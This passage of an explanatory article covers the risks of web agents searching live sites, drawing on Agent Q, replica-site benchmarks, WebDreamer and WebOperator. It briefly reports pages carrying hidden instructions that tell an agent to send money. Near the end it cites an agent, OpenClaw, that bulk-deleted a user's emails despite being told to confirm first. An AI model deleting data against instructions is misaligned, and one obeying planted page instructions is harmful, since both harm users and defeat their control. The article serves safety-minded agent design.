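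Labenz had also been trying an unreleased MultiOn app and did not think it could replace a human assistant. Asked to find football tickets, the agent searched a ticket site but then reported trouble finding tickets that were plainly on the screen. Garg replied that a benchmark is a narrow domain and that MultiOn had trained its agent separately on each site. He said performance on the open web would not match the benchmark results until MultiOn could do that for every website. He expected skills to carry over well between similar sites, such as online shops, but gave no figures.

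MultiOn does not appear to have released Agent Q to the public. Its documentation still describes its agent as "V1 Beta" and lists Agent Q support as part of an "upcoming" version 2.0. The latest entry in MultiOn's release notes (2024) is dated 18 June 2024, two months before the Agent Q announcement. Some customers may have received parts of the method, since Garg told Labenz that MultiOn was working with clients on narrow agents of this kind.

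In MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024), Omar Shaya, by then CEO, announced that Garg was leaving and that MultiOn would take a new name and build only consumer products. He said the market for agents had become crowded. The update does not mention Agent Q. YesPress' *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"* gives the new name as Please and describes an assistant that books restaurants and manages calendars, with help from people if needed. The assistant's App Store listing includes a "Human Help Request" for €2.99.

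Div Garg founded a new company, AGI, Inc., which is also known as The AGI Company. The Agent Q paper uses the latter name. The company produced a short course, *Building AI Browser Agents*, with the online education company DeepLearning.AI, and it was listed in April 2025. Garg teaches the course with Naman Garg, a co-author of the paper, and one lesson explains Agent Q.

### Why searching a live website is risky

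The main danger, as Putta and colleagues warned, is that an agent searching a live site can make many mistakes, because a search has to try actions that may turn out badly. They gave email, payments and filings as examples of areas where mistakes can be hard to reverse. They wrote that this risk limits the websites on which Agent Q can safely operate, and that the agent might need extra safety critics and human involvement in training. They also suggested that a different search method might suit live sites better, since MCTS could require many risky interactions.

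As a partial solution, Putta and colleagues trained the agent on stored attempts, so that neither DPO nor the finished agent has to search the live site. Many other forms of reinforcement learning keep collecting new attempts during training, which the team considered costly and possibly dangerous for agents, and called "not scalable to real interactive environments".

However, Agent Q had to collect the stored attempts on the live site. Unless the team blocked the final click, the 600 successful trajectories used for RFT would have created about 600 real reservations that someone had to cancel. MCTS would have added more, because it runs each attempt to the end and can complete several bookings for the same request. A diner can usually cancel a reservation, but an agent that explored bank transfers this way could send the same payment several times.

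The 95.4% result depends on test-time search, which exposes the user to this risk. If the search learns from completed attempts, as it does in training, a user who wants one table could end up with three reservations, two of them wrong. The agent could stop each attempt just before the final click, but it would then have less evidence about which attempt would have worked.

Garg told Labenz that MultiOn had spent a lot of time on detecting which actions are reversible. He said a small, cheap model could handle those, but a purchase justified much more checking, even if the task then took 20 minutes. In an interview for Cerebral Valley's *AGI, Inc* in early 2025, he described another danger, that a web page may contain hidden or misleading instructions for the agent, such as a request to send money. He said he had seen this happen at MultiOn. An agent that explores more pages has more chances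 to encounter such instructions.

### Practicing on copies of websites

One remedy is to run the agent on a copy of the site, where its mistakes do no harm. Garg and Motwani, who co-wrote the Agent Q paper, were the corresponding authors on *REAL* (2025), a benchmark with replicas of 11 widely used websites. It has 112 tasks, according to its abstract, and many of them involve changing something on the site. In one example, the agent must rebook the user's previous accommodation in London and message the landlord. A failed attempt on the real site could cost money and confuse the landlord.

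A copy of a site also makes success easier to check. A program checks the agent's actions by comparing the site's stored data before and after the attempt, which can show whether a booking exists and for which dates. A language model judges only the agent's written answers, using a set of criteria. Agent Q had to rely on GPT-4V to judge success on OpenTable.

Researchers also use simulated sites because they stay the same. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious tasks such as collecting information from many pages, uses them because product listings and review counts on live sites change too often for a fair test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has 10 simulated sites and 1,800 tasks, each with a fixed starting state and a recorded solution. The same actions always have the same effects, which makes it easier to find the step where an attempt failed. Such sites also suit tree search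 because a program can restore an earlier page exactly.

It is less certain how well skills learned on a copy work on the original. Garg told Cerebral Valley that an agent able to do a task on one of his company's replicas should be able to do it on the real site. Yao and colleagues' shopping agent provides some support for this, as it kept most of its success rate when it moved from WebShop to Amazon. However, xLAM had also trained on WebShop and failed every OpenTable booking. Moving from WebShop to OpenTable is a much bigger change than moving from a close replica to its original, but even a close replica becomes outdated when the real site changes its layout.

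Copies of websites also weaken the Agent Q paper's argument against reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. An agent can make thousands of attempts on a replica without affecting real users or businesses, though the objection still applies to training on live sites. By early 2025, Garg had become more enthusiastic about reinforcement learning. He credited the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with showing that it works with language models at scale, and said that AGI, Inc. was researching it for agents.

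### Predicting the result before clicking

An agent can also avoid some mistakes by predicting what an action will do before taking it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues used this idea in WebDreamer, which they described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). They listed Agent Q among methods that depend on backtracking, which they considered very difficult, if not infeasible, on real websites. Agent Q's results suggest that search is at least possible on OpenTable, a live site where an agent can start a new booking after a failed one.

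At each step, WebDreamer proposes several actions and removes those that seem irrelevant. A language model then describes in words how each remaining action would change the page. GPT-4o scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several such scores. In one example, an agent looking for a disk can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it and repeats the process on the page that actually loads.

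Agent Q searched by taking actions in a real browser, whereas Hao and colleagues' search had relied on predictions of what actions would do. WebDreamer goes back to planning with such predictions and uses the browser only to carry out the action it has chosen.

Gu and colleagues compared three ways of running GPT-4o as an agent:

| Test | No planning | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
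| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks on simulated sites | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on real sites | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not tested |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on real sites | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not tested |

On the simulated sites, WebDreamer achieved about 70% of the gain from tree search in much less time. On the copy of Reddit, a task took 84 seconds on average without planning, 234 seconds with WebDreamer and 972 seconds with tree search. The tests were small, and WebDreamer completed about 14 more tasks than the agent without planning on VisualWebArena, 11 more on Online-Mind2Web and 5 more on Mind2Web-Live. Any one of these gains could be partly luck, but improvement on all three is encouraging.

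The method works only as well as its predictions. If the model misunderstands what a button does, the agent may click it when it shouldn't. Gu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead worked best. Looking that far can help the agent avoid an obviously wrong page, but it may not reveal that a date entered now will ruin a booking six steps later.

Because GPT-4o was slow and expensive, the team also trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions. It did nearly as well as GPT-4o, with success rates of 21.9%, 35.0% and 24.0% on the three tests. Its more than 3.1 million training examples came from a program that clicked and typed more or less at random on web pages. The team removed potentially harmful data afterward, but that could not undo any effects of the clicks. Prediction therefore reduces the need to explore during a user's task, but training a good predictor may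 still require exploring real pages.

### Postponing irreversible actions

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) kept tree search in the browser but took more care over which actions the agent tries first. They discussed several earlier tree-search agents, though not Agent Q. They rejected MCTS for this purpose because it runs many attempts to the end and requires resource-intensive resets.

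WebOperator separates safe actions, such as scrolling or opening a menu, from destructive ones, which change data on the server or in the browser's storage. Before taking an action, it uses simple rules to predict whether the action is destructive. It treats pressing Enter and most button clicks as potentially destructive, with exceptions for buttons with labels such as "back" and "search". It tries safe actions first and postpones destructive ones until they seem justified.

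After each action, the program inspects the requests that the browser sent to the site. Requests that only retrieve data are usually harmless, but one that submits or deletes data has probably changed something. When the program finds such a request, it stops trying to return to earlier pages and starts a new search tree from the current page.

Returning to an earlier page by repeating the old clicks can also cause trouble, because the clicks may have a different effect the second time. WebOperator therefore repeats them in a separate browser tab and compares each page with its stored record. If a page has changed, WebOperator stops trying to go back and leaves the main tab unchanged.

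With GPT-4o, WebOperator succeeded on 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. Koh and colleagues' tree search had reached 19.2% with the same model, but the two systems differed in much more than their handling of destructive actions. Dihan and colleagues tested the contribution of each part of WebOperator on 155 tasks. A basic agent succeeded on 47.7%. Improving how the agent proposed actions, including filtering out impossible ones such as clicking a disabled button, raised this to 54.8% before any tree search was added.

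Adding ordinary tree search then reduced success to 51.6%. Handling destructive actions and using saved addresses to return to earlier pages did not change that figure. Success rose to 58.7% only when the team added better rules for choosing the next action, and to 60.0% with the separate tab. The complete search beat the best version without search by about 5 points, or 8 tasks. The sample is small, but the results suggest that tree search can reduce success on websites unless the agent chooses actions carefully and can return to earlier pages reliably.

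The safety rules are also imprecise. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive. A false alarm mostly wastes time. A missed destructive action is more serious because the second check happens after the click, when it can report a deleted record to the program but can't restore it.

On OpenTable, this kind of agent could explore dates and seating options first and leave "Complete reservation" until last, which would be much safer than completing several bookings to see which one is correct. However, the agent would have to choose using a model's estimate of how promising each action is, without seeing the outcomes. Agent Q's training used those outcomes to correct its critic's rankings.

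### Web agents in 2026

Dihan and colleagues list WebArena success rates from 15.0% to 53.0% for web agents published in 2024. More recent agents have scored higher on the replica sites in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, although the tasks there are different. In the published REAL results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a success rate of 74.7% and an Anthropic computer-use agent has 72.7%. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so these results probably understate what the best agents can do in late 2026.

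Agents can do better still on a narrow set of tasks. AGI, Inc.'s *What is REAL Bench?* reports that the company's agent, AGI-0, succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 shopping tasks on a cloned site, compared with about 76.2% for controlling computers more generally. The company built both the agent and the cloned site, so the shopping result is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform on unfamiliar websites. Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of work. *CAP* (2026), for example, is designed for agents that work across several sites.

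The remaining failures matter a lot for everyday use, because at 95% reliability one booking in 20 goes wrong. Garg told Cerebral Valley that getting from 95% to 99% is the most expensive and time-consuming part of building an agent.

Mistakes that are hard to reverse also remain a problem. In 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a user whose agent, OpenClaw, deleted emails from their inbox in bulk after being told to confirm before acting. The user could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. A confirmation step built into the email software would have been safer because it would not have depended on the agent following an instruction.
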